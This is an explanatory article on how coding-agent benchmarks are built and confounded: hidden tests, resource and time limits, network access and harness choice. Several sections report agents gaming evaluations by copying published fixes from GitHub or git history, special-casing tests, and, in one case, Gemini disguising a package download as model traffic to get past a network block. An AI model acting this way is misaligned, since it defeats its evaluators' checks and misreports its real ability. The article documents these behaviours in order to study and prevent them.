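*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a different source of correct answers. The agent receives a finished program and its user documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. It can run the program as often as it likes but cannot read it, because the file's permissions allow only execution. For example, the agent can find out how the program handles an empty file by giving it one.

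The benchmark has 200 tasks, from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The agent chooses the programming language and the design. Hidden tests, with a median of 770 per task, then run the new program and compare its printed output, exit codes and files with those of the original.

Yang and colleagues had another agent study the original source code and write the tests to exercise as much of it as possible. They discarded any test that the original program did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. Across 100 of the projects, the tests ran an average of 79.7% of the lines of code, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests.

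Hidden tests can be unfair when they check details that the task description leaves out. For example, one SWE-bench test rejected correct fixes that lacked a function called get_annotation. ProgramBench largely avoids this problem because an agent can find out what a test expects by running the same command on the original program. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation.

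So an agent can get the right answer to almost any question about the program, but it has to decide what to ask. None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested in May 2026 passed all the tests for any task. The table shows the differences in how four of them worked.

| Model | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Median commands per task | Typical share of the final code written in one step |
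|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 157 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 868 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92 | 53% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 17 | Nearly all |

Between 23% and 34% of these models' actions were queries to the original program. GPT 5.4 ran a median of 17 commands, so it can have made only a handful of queries before it wrote almost its entire program at once. It had budget left, since each run could last six hours and 1,000 steps. Across all nine models, 98% of runs ended because the agent chose to submit. Making more queries was not enough by itself, though. Sonnet 4.6 ran over five times as many commands as Opus 4.7 and did worse.

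These results are for models from the first half of 2026 in one very simple harness. A harness can also require the model to compare its program with the original, instead of leaving that choice to the model. *HarnessPro* (2026) describes one for GPT-5.5 in which the agent builds from the documentation and its own queries, checks the new program against the original and reserves time for a clean rebuild.

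An agent with access to the finished program could submit a few lines of code that forward every request to the original, and this submission would pass all the tests. The task instructions in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), which also uses ProgramBench, forbid this. They also forbid agents to look for the program's source code and tell them to work only from what they observe, even if they recognise the program.

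### Code that passes the tests without solving the task

Showing a model the full test files carries a similar risk. A model could pass all 26 tests of the text-cutting function with 26 lines that each check for one input and return the expected answer, but the function would fail on any new text. Milder versions are harder to spot. A model might fix only the case reported in an error message, or add a special rule for empty texts because one test uses one, and leave the underlying mistake in place.

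The more attempts a model makes against the same tests, the more likely it is that a wrong program passes, even if the model never tries to cheat. This is why the stricter tests of HumanEval+ lowered pass@100 more than pass@1. The same problem arises when an agent revises its code until the visible tests pass, because it may stop at a wrong program that those tests don't catch.

The usual protection is to score the work with other tests that the model cannot see. METR hid the project's tests to make it much harder for an agent to "reward hack", or earn the score without doing the task. It also checked the passing submissions by hand and found none that special-cased the tests, but it had to exclude several runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

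In *i added an open weights model to my coding benchmark*, the software company Latitude describes a run in which the Chinese model Kimi correctly identified a bug in code that passes events between parts of a program. The successful fixes added a one-line guard, but Kimi rewrote the central loop and failed the hidden test. All three Claude models had failed in the same way. Latitude concludes that open and closed models look equally good when they can work against a failing test. The experiment is too small to establish that in general, but it shows how a visible test can hide differences between models.

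Hidden tests also miss bugs. Angular Architects' *Loop Engineering with Super Mario and Twelve AI Coding Agents* reports on a trial in which the reviewer read every agent's changes, ran every test suite and then played the game. The reviewer noticed only while playing that an enemy was doing a "moonwalk", which no test suite had caught.

It can still be reasonable to show models the tests. Programmers often have an existing test suite, and a team that writes its tests first wants an agent that can work from them. Visible tests also avoid unfairly penalizing a model for missing requirements that appear only in the tests. An evaluator can keep these advantages by showing some of the tests and scoring with others. If the visible and hidden tests are about equally hard, the gap between their pass rates is an estimate of how far the model fitted its code to the visible ones.

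### Passing tests and producing usable work

Code that passes well-hidden tests may still not be ready to use, and METR measured this gap for one agent. It chose 18 tasks from two mature open-source projects. The projects' human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task in a basic harness. In 38% of runs (95% interval ±19 points), its code passed the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

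METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that the project could accept none of them without substantial extra work, not even the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts of the new code without adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
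| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the core function were about as common in the submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. METR could therefore infer little about the rest of the work from a pass, although four submissions are very few to judge by. One of the four also had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had not caught.

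The passing submissions were still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring one up to standard, about a third of the time the original work took. The estimate is rough because METR's own reviewers made it, not the maintainers.

Agents might do better outside this study. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict rules about documentation and style, which a private script or a prototype doesn't need. The harness was basic, and METR suggests that project-specific instructions with good examples might close part of the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an early-2025 model, so zero out of 15 is not a reliable estimate of the rate for current agents.

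According to METR, the gap might persist as models improve because developers increasingly train models by rewarding results that software can check, such as passing tests. This could improve the abilities that benchmarks measure faster than the ones they miss. But METR also saw the agent make partial progress on documentation and on writing its own tests, so these skills might improve at a similar pace while lagging behind. Repeating the manual review with later models could distinguish these possibilities.

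## What must be the same in every model's environment?

An agent works on a machine that the evaluator sets up, and a difference between two machines can look like a difference between two models. The machine usually starts from a container image, a saved copy of an operating system with its programs, software packages and project files. The evaluator also limits processors, memory and time, and decides whether the agent can reach the internet. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which scores agents on how much they speed up existing programs, gives each task four or eight processor cores, 4 to 32 GiB (roughly gigabytes) of memory and eight hours. It also specifies the exact Intel processor, because its scores measure speed.

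### Packages and versions

The agent's software can clash with the grader's. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a harder successor to SWE-bench and ran three models on its 642 tasks in three harnesses. Two of the harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, used their own copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, while the grader used a different one. In 13 trials the agent rebuilt a compiled component with the harness's copy, and the grader then crashed on that component and counted the trial as a failure. Seven of these trials were Kimi K3's, five in Pi and two in OpenCode. Kimi K3 scored 1.7 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, and if all seven programs were otherwise correct, the clash accounts for about half a point of that gap.

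Packages also change after a benchmark's release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, some tasks relied on outside software that had since changed, some had limits too tight for valid solutions to finish, and some had instructions that did not match the tests. Repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the order of the 19 agents (a rank correlation of 0.958). A shared defect can therefore distort every agent's score and still leave the ranking usable.

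An image can also be too new. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on its machine, but the evaluators had built the image after the bug was fixed, so the bug did not occur. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem, so it looked for the solution.

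Evaluators sometimes leave out a task because they cannot get its environment to work. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. A model that scores 70% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from about 67% to 71% on all 500, depending on how it does on the other 23.

### Memory and processors

An agent's memory use jumps when it starts a large program. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured changes of up to 2.9 GB within one second, and 98.5% of the memory bursts came while the agent was using a tool. Container software has one setting for the amount of memory it guarantees and another for the limit at which it kills the container. If both have the same value, one brief burst can end a run.

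Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that infrastructure errors caused up to 6% of tasks to fail. Its system had treated each task's recommended resources as both the guaranteed amount and the limit, whereas the leaderboard's provider allowed short bursts above the limit. Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

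Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. Between strict enforcement and the threefold setting, scores changed no more than chance would explain (p = 0.40), because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then raised the score by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the additional memory let the agent solve tasks in ways that the limit had ruled out. The score rose by six points in total from the strictest setting to the loosest.

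A task that asks for a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another, shows how memory limits could change the ranking of models. Some models begin by installing a large set of Python data-science packages, and under a tight limit the machine runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The first approach is therefore a disadvantage only when the limit is tight. Anthropic saw the same trend in several of its own models, with gains of different sizes, but did not rigorously test other companies' models. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

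It also recommends a kill limit well above the guaranteed amount, but low enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources met that condition.

A published resource limit may not be enforced. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, sets a memory limit of 8 GiB for its containers, but its software only records the limit, and measured use sometimes exceeds it. Its prompt also states how much memory and how many processors the agent has, so anyone who changes the allocation has to update the prompt too, or the agent will plan for the wrong resources.

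More processors can lower a score. Dan and colleagues found that a tool for running Python tests in parallel set the number of worker processes automatically. On small test files it started as many as 128 and crashed, reporting that no tests had run. They limited it to four workers on 239 tasks.

Evaluators must also decide whether the agent or the infrastructure is responsible for a crash. *Accelerate Bench* excludes runs that its own infrastructure interrupted, but scores those in which the agent used up the memory. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark on software for running AI models, counts harness faults separately and scores a missing answer as zero, since dropping it would reward models that give up. Both rules are sensible, but they depend on a reasonable memory limit. Under Anthropic's strictest setting, holding the agent responsible would have meant counting a brief spike in memory use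 as a failure to write code.

### The clock

Under a time limit, a model's score depends on the speed of its servers and harness as well as the quality of its code. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) ran four models on a private set of 80 tasks and stopped every run after 20 minutes. Of the 81 graded runs that reached the limit, 22 had already produced a program that passed the hidden tests.

The time limit affected some set-ups far more than others. GPT-5.5 never reached it in 160 runs in OpenAI's own harness, while DeepSeek V3.2 reached it in 29 of 80. Claude Opus 4.8 reached it once in 160 runs in Anthropic's harness, and 32 times in deepagents, a harness that works with models from many companies. Eleven of those 32 runs passed. Arjmandi graded whatever code was present at the deadline, which put deepagents 1.25 points ahead. The original plan was to count every timeout as a failure,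 which would have put deepagents almost six points behind. With only 80 tasks, either gap could be due to chance, but the choice of rule would have changed which entry ranked first on a leaderboard.

The same rule mattered on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where each run had 50 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of 642 runs, and 65 of those passed. Counting them as failures would have lowered its score of 94.9% by ten points.

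A short time limit is more likely to stop slower models. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), the limit stopped 12.6% of runs by a 31-billion-parameter model and 0.3% of runs by a much smaller one, although the two ran on different set-ups. Long limits do not always remove the difference. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) allowed five hours, and the share of runs that reached the limit still ranged from 0.3% in the OpenHands harness to 5.7% in OpenClaw. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), which allowed 210 minutes, only 0.9% of attempts failed by running out of time.

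A model that reaches the time limit might not have done better with more time. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) raised the limit for one model in OpenCode from 96 minutes to ten hours. Timeouts fell from 12 to none, but passes rose only from 31 to 32 of 89 trials. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), in which agents look for bugs in interactive software, found no significant difference between budgets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 minutes. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, Buchanan and colleagues found that switching harness lowered the same OpenAI model's score by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget closed the gap.

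To set limits for version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose settings that did not affect the results, including eight hours for every task. It now requires a full rerun after any change to the agent's resources. The importance of such changes became clear in 2025, when a submission that seemed to have taken first place turned out to have altered the time limits. Terminal-Bench (2025) compares this to giving one student longer in an exam.

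### Files left on the machine

An agent can find the answer in a file that the evaluators forgot to remove, most often in the history kept by git, the software that records every change to a project. If the image contains later changes, it contains the fix. Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, searched the history for the fix in 9% of its 731 runs on SWE-Bench Pro. In the finite element study, agents in early runs looked for the reference programs elsewhere on the machine, so Hamdi and colleagues moved OpenHands into a container without access to those programs.

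Leftover files can also make correct work fail. Python stores compiled copies of programs and reuses them if the original's size and timestamp seem unchanged. Dan and colleagues found a case where an agent had temporarily set its changes aside with git, and the grader then loaded a compiled copy of the old code. In 44 other runs, the agent had correctly updated a test data file that the hidden tests also changed, and the grader could not apply its version over the agent's.

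Their remedy is to save the agent's changes, apply them to a fresh copy of the image and run the tests there. This also stops an agent from passing by altering the machine. In a demonstration, a scripted agent that fixed nothing replaced Python with a script that printed "PASSED", and the old grader gave it full marks. Similarly, when real agents could not download a package, they built fake versions of it outside the project, and their programs passed on their own machines but failed on a clean one.

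### Looking up the published fix

When a benchmark is made from old bugs in public projects, the solutions are on the web. Liu and Han at first gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 trials (71%). Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen models passed 96% of the trials in which they fetched the fix, compared with 71% of those in which they never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all these results and cut off network access.

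Jain, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, measured the effect on rankings. Cursor ran 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting on SWE-bench Multilingual with the usual access, then again with the project's history removed and the network closed except for downloading packages. The table shows five of the combinations.

| Model and reasoning setting | Open (rank) | Sealed (rank) |
|---|---|---|
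| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% (1) | 82.0% (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 79.5% (8) | 74.4% (14) |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% (9) | 71.6% (18) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8% (11) | 74.4% (13) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% (15) | 76.1% (8) |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from ninth place to last. Opus 4.6 rose seven places because it had gained almost nothing from the open environment. Scores in the middle of the table are close, so a few of these places could change by chance, but Composer's 7.5-point drop is less likely to be due to chance. On SWE-Bench Pro, Composer's score fell by 20.7 points and Opus 4.8's by 14.1. The result is more credible because Cursor published it even though it reflects badly on its own product.

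Copying raises scores by less than the number of copied solutions suggests. According to an automated review of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-Bench Pro, the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 400 tasks. With the environment sealed, it solved only about 100 fewer tasks, so it could probably have solved most of the other copied tasks without help. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that a model that had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

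No fixed correction can allow for this, because how often models look for fixes online varies too much. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web in 57% of its runs on SWE-Bench Pro, while the newer Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs on the repaired version. The rate also depends on the instructions. Cursor saw more attempts when it told models to keep working without stopping.

### Sealed or open

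To seal the environment, Dan and colleagues let the agent's machine reach only the model, and switch off web tools that run on other machines. During one run, Gemini disguised a request for a package as traffic to the model, and the restriction blocked it. Liu and Han also provide a local copy of the package library, since a project may need software that its image lacks. They dropped eight tasks whose tests call a public website. They also installed OpenCode's search program in advance, because OpenCode normally downloads it on first use and would have been at a disadvantage without it.

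The argument for leaving the network on is that programmers constantly use it to read documentation, install packages and search for error messages, so a model that does this well is more useful than its score without network access suggests. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, left the internet on for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install what they needed, but this also let agents find newer versions of the code with the bug already fixed. Models can still recall memorised fixes when the network is off.

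But a programmer facing a new bug has no published fix to find. (If a later release has fixed the bug, copying the fix is sensible, but it takes searching more than programming.) An open network therefore suits tasks whose solutions are not online, but not old public bugs. *ProjDevBench* (2026), which has agents develop whole projects, gives them full internet access. Jain makes the same distinction and says Cursor prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench, where agents can use their tools normally. However, outsiders cannot check a private benchmark's tasks.

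Even new tasks need some checking if agents have network access. In the finite element study, agents used a browser in 30 of 510 OpenHands runs. Some agents downloaded benchmark files, and the researchers could tell that these covered only older tasks only because they had examined what the agents did. NIST recommends reviewing run transcripts for cheating and agreeing on what agents may use for each benchmark.

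## Should all models use the same harness, or each its own?

Agents on identical machines can still use different harnesses, and public rankings handle this differently. The leading models in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard* all run in one harness, Terminus 2. Terminal-Bench's ranking for version 3.0 shows most models in their makers' own products, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Tencent's Hunyuan Hy4 in Claude Code alongside GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Kimi 3.1 Pro in Kimi Code. Its top five entries use four harnesses and differ by at most five of the 122 tasks, so a small advantage from one harness could reorder them.

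### What each design measures

If every model uses the same harness, a gap between two scores comes from the models or from chance. Evaluators often choose mini-SWE-agent for this purpose. It gives the model little more than a command line, which limits how much the result depends on the skill of the harness's makers. Using a shared harness can shrink a lead that a company has announced. OpenAI reported a score of 88.0 for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), the model scores only about 81 to 83 in mini-SWE-agent, and its lead over the Claude models narrows or reverses.

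But a ranking made in one harness may not hold in another, because even a simple harness suits some models and settings better than others. mini-SWE-agent does not shorten long conversations, and in one run by Liu and Han, 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 trials ended because the conversation exceeded the model's context window, though the model failed most of those tasks in other harnesses too. With its reasoning switched off, another Qwen model scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent but slightly higher in Claude Code and OpenCode. Liu and Han also cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another.

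Running each model in its maker's harness comes closer to measuring what customers get. In *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to go further and score the whole system, because engineers never use a model without a harness, an environment and some source of feedback. They work at Tessl, a company in this business. They list nine Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6, each in a different harness, with scores from 58.0% to 79.8%. The lowest score came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, though some of the other teams may have tuned theirs to the benchmark.

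Popular harnesses also change quickly, with more than two releases a day according to a study that Liu and Han cite, so a score applies only to the version tested. When each model has its own harness, a gap in scores could come from the model or the harness, as with the 16-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on office tasks.

A crossed design, which runs every model in every harness, gets around this. It separates the effects of the model, the harness and their interaction, which is how much better or worse a pairing does than the separate model and harness effects would predict. Crossing six models with six harnesses takes 36 sets of runs, compared with six if each model runs in only one harness, and reruns multiply that. Some pairings also need additional software. For example, Claude Code connects to other companies' models through a compatibility layer, which might itself cause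 a poor result.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

The cost of crossing is worthwhile only if harnesses matter enough. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that they often matter more than the model, and call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. They write B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H and define two variances (a variance is the average squared distance from the mean):

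- HV(M), the variance of one model's scores across harnesses
- MV(H), the variance of different models' scores in one harness

The thesis is that HV is often at least as large as MV. It applies only to models of comparable ability on long tasks, in which the agent has to use tools and recover from errors over many steps. A crossed experiment under those conditions would be evidence against the thesis if the average MV exceeded the average HV.

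Zhang and colleagues base their reasoning on control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback. The model chooses each action from the text the harness gives it. It can use an earlier step only if the harness keeps that step in the context, and it can respond to an error only if the harness passes the error on. They argue that the harness therefore governs whether a run keeps moving towards its goal, how fast relevant information drops out of the context, and how many steps pass before a correction reaches the model. A better model makes fewer errors, but in their account it does not improve the response to the errors that still occur.

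That last step is too strong. A model with a command line can rerun a test, reread a file or write itself notes, and a better model may do these things more often without help from the harness. Zhang and colleagues reply that companies have made their harnesses more complex as models improved, which suggests to them that models still need the support. But the added complexity may bring no benefit. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain across the releases with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled. In their own tests of Claude Opus 5, they removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, or went back to a release from a year earlier. Each change left the model within one task of its usual result on 45 hard tasks.

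In published results, the same model's score sometimes differs greatly between harnesses. On SWE-Bench Pro, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in a more general-purpose one. Different teams built these harnesses with different amounts of effort, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment.

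Three models each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each of three harnesses, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The minimal harness could not compress the conversation, retry a failed tool or check the work. The improved one added compression and retries. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Variance across harnesses |
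|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 13.7 |
| Variance across models | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | |

GLM-5.1, for example, averages 58.2%. Its three scores are 5.7, 1.7 and 7.3 points from that average, and the mean of the squared differences is 29.6. The average variance is 18.5 across harnesses and 2.4 across models, a ratio of 7.8.

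Zhang and colleagues also report that switching harnesses reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a half-point lead, which is a single solved task because each score covers 200 trials. The other three depend on gaps of two to five points, and Liu and Han cite a study in which ten reruns of the same set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points.

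The ratio of 7.8 also depends heavily on which models and harnesses were compared. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were nearly tied on a public leaderboard, and they designed the three harnesses to differ. Adding a much weaker model would lower the ratio, and adding a worse harness would raise it. They do not claim that 7.8 is universal. The gain from the minimal to the full harness looks solid, because every model gained between 8.5 and 13 points. However, an evaluator choosing between finished products needs to know how much those products differ from one another.

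### Changing the harness or just running it again

Liu and Han answer that question for three harnesses that people use: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They ran seven models in all three and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. The repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance, which gives a baseline for judging the effect of changing the harness. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified each model passed, with one number per run.

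| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

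No harness scores highest with every model. Averaged over the seven models, the largest gap between any two harnesses is 1.5 points, which chance could easily produce.

Pass rates can hide changes that cancel out, so Liu and Han also counted the tasks whose outcome differed between two runs. At the median, rerunning changed 13% of outcomes, switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. The agent's choice of files to edit followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means that two trials edited exactly the same files, similarity was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for harness switches and 0.74 for model switches.

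Individual harnesses also did not seem to win reliably on particular tasks. Liu and Han compared harnesses using the two Qwen models. On tasks where two harnesses gave different results in both runs, the same harness won both times on five tasks, and the winner changed on seven. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

Since 45 tasks are too few to detect modest differences, Liu and Han ran four of the models on 445 other tasks from the benchmark. In eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses, the 90% interval ruled out a gap of more than five points. Averaged over the four models, scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart. Even with 445 tasks, a single run could mislead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three harnesses in its first run, but in its second run it scored 3.4 points lower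 in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode. That gap was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.024), but not after they combined the two runs.

Some pairings of model and harness did differ by more than chance would explain. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks. The likely cause is a limit on the length of each response. When a response reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 trials ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. Raising the limit increased passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

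With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode passed 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, a lead of 14 percentage points for OpenCode. On the larger set, the gap was less than two points. Liu and Han conclude that a difference found with one model, or on one set of tasks, does not carry over to another.

Their results can be used to run the test that Zhang and colleagues proposed. The full set of models differs too much in score for the thesis to apply, but GLM-5.3-Flash, HY4-Preview and the two DeepSeek models scored similarly. With scores averaged over reruns, the ratio of harness variance to model variance for these four is about 0.4, so the model mattered more than the harness on these tasks, contrary to the thesis. The ratio is based on only 45 tasks, and much of the variance between models comes from the unusually good results of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in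 OpenCode.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 gives a similar answer with far more trials. Dan and colleagues ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and a weaker model called Inkling on all 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. They then split the variation in the 5,778 outcomes, each a pass or a fail, into its sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which task it was | 31.7% |
| Which model | 2.7% |
| Which harness | 0.3% |
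| How model and harness fit together | 0.4% |
| Differences between runs of the same task | 65.0% |

The shares for model and harness are small because a single outcome depends mostly on the task and on chance. Models can still differ noticeably in their average scores. Inkling scored between 84.1% and 91.6%, while the other two stayed between 95.6% and 97.7%. The shares are useful for comparing the two factors, and the model's is about nine times the harness's. Using Zhang and colleagues' method, which works from pass rates, the ratio of harness variance to model variance is about 0.2.

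Most of the variation comes from Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other harnesses. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are close enough in ability to test the thesis, but they solved almost every task, so neither the model nor the harness could make much difference. Only one of the six comparisons between harnesses for these two models was significant, Kimi K3's 1.7-point gap between Pi and OpenCode, and the Node version conflict may account for some of that gap.

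Zhang and colleagues stopped each trial after 50 steps, which might help explain why they found much larger harness effects. On Liu and Han's hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. Under a tight limit, a harness that wastes steps fails tasks it would otherwise finish. A poor connection between a harness and the benchmark can also exaggerate harness effects. Liu and Han describe a comparison in which five harnesses running the same model differed by 27.4 points. One of them scored 19.1% with a basic adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

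The thesis therefore seems right about badly connected or poorly equipped harnesses, and about models that are nearly tied. It does not fit the evidence from these two studies as a general claim about finished harnesses, because most models' pass rates changed little when the harness changed.

### Differences in tokens and cost

Harnesses that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses, with one run of each combination. The 50 tasks came from Terminal-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of command-line tasks from Alibaba.

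| Harness | Qwen, tasks passed | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tasks passed | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Pass rates for the same model differed between harnesses by at most eight percentage points, or four tasks. The same paper's breakdown of failures gives solved counts that differ from these by up to two tasks, so the differences in pass rate are even less certain. Token counts were about 40 times higher in OpenCode than in Goose.

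That ratio is probably too high. Qwen's runs in Goose averaged about 18 turns and 13,500 tokens per task, or about 750 tokens per turn. That seems low, because a model normally receives its instructions and the whole conversation again on every turn, and the instructions alone included a shared guide to four working methods. Goose reports only a total, which may leave out most of this repeated text. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently but consider the ratio robust.

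Using 40 times the tokens would not cost 40 times as much, since cached text is cheaper. Liu and Han calculated costs from each provider's prices. On the 45 hardest tasks, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks.

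No harness uses the fewest tokens with every model. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens with mini-SWE-agent, because it took more steps and each step added to a history that the harness never shortened.

Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* also points to large differences in cost. Runta, which sells a platform for running agents, tested Kimi K3 in 12 harness configurations, with 30 trials in each. Codex passed the most trials, 20, while OpenCode and Hermes passed the fewest, 15 each. Kimi Code, from the model's own maker, passed 17. With 30 trials each, chance could produce differences of this size. The median cost per task ranged from $1.05 to $18.34. For successful tasks alone, the median ranged from $0.06 to $0.29. Claude Code was the most expensive by both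 measures.

### A maker's own harness against a generic one

Most of these tests ran open models in other companies' harnesses, so they provide little evidence on whether a model does best in the harness its maker designed for it. Liu and Han did test two models in their makers' harnesses. On the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in other harnesses. On the larger set it scored about two points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 of the 45 hardest tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three.

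Arjmandi tested the question directly on 80 private tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each worked in their maker's harness and in deepagents.

| Model | Maker's harness | deepagents | Advantage of the maker's harness (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points (−10.0 to 7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | 1.25 points (−4.4 to 6.9) |

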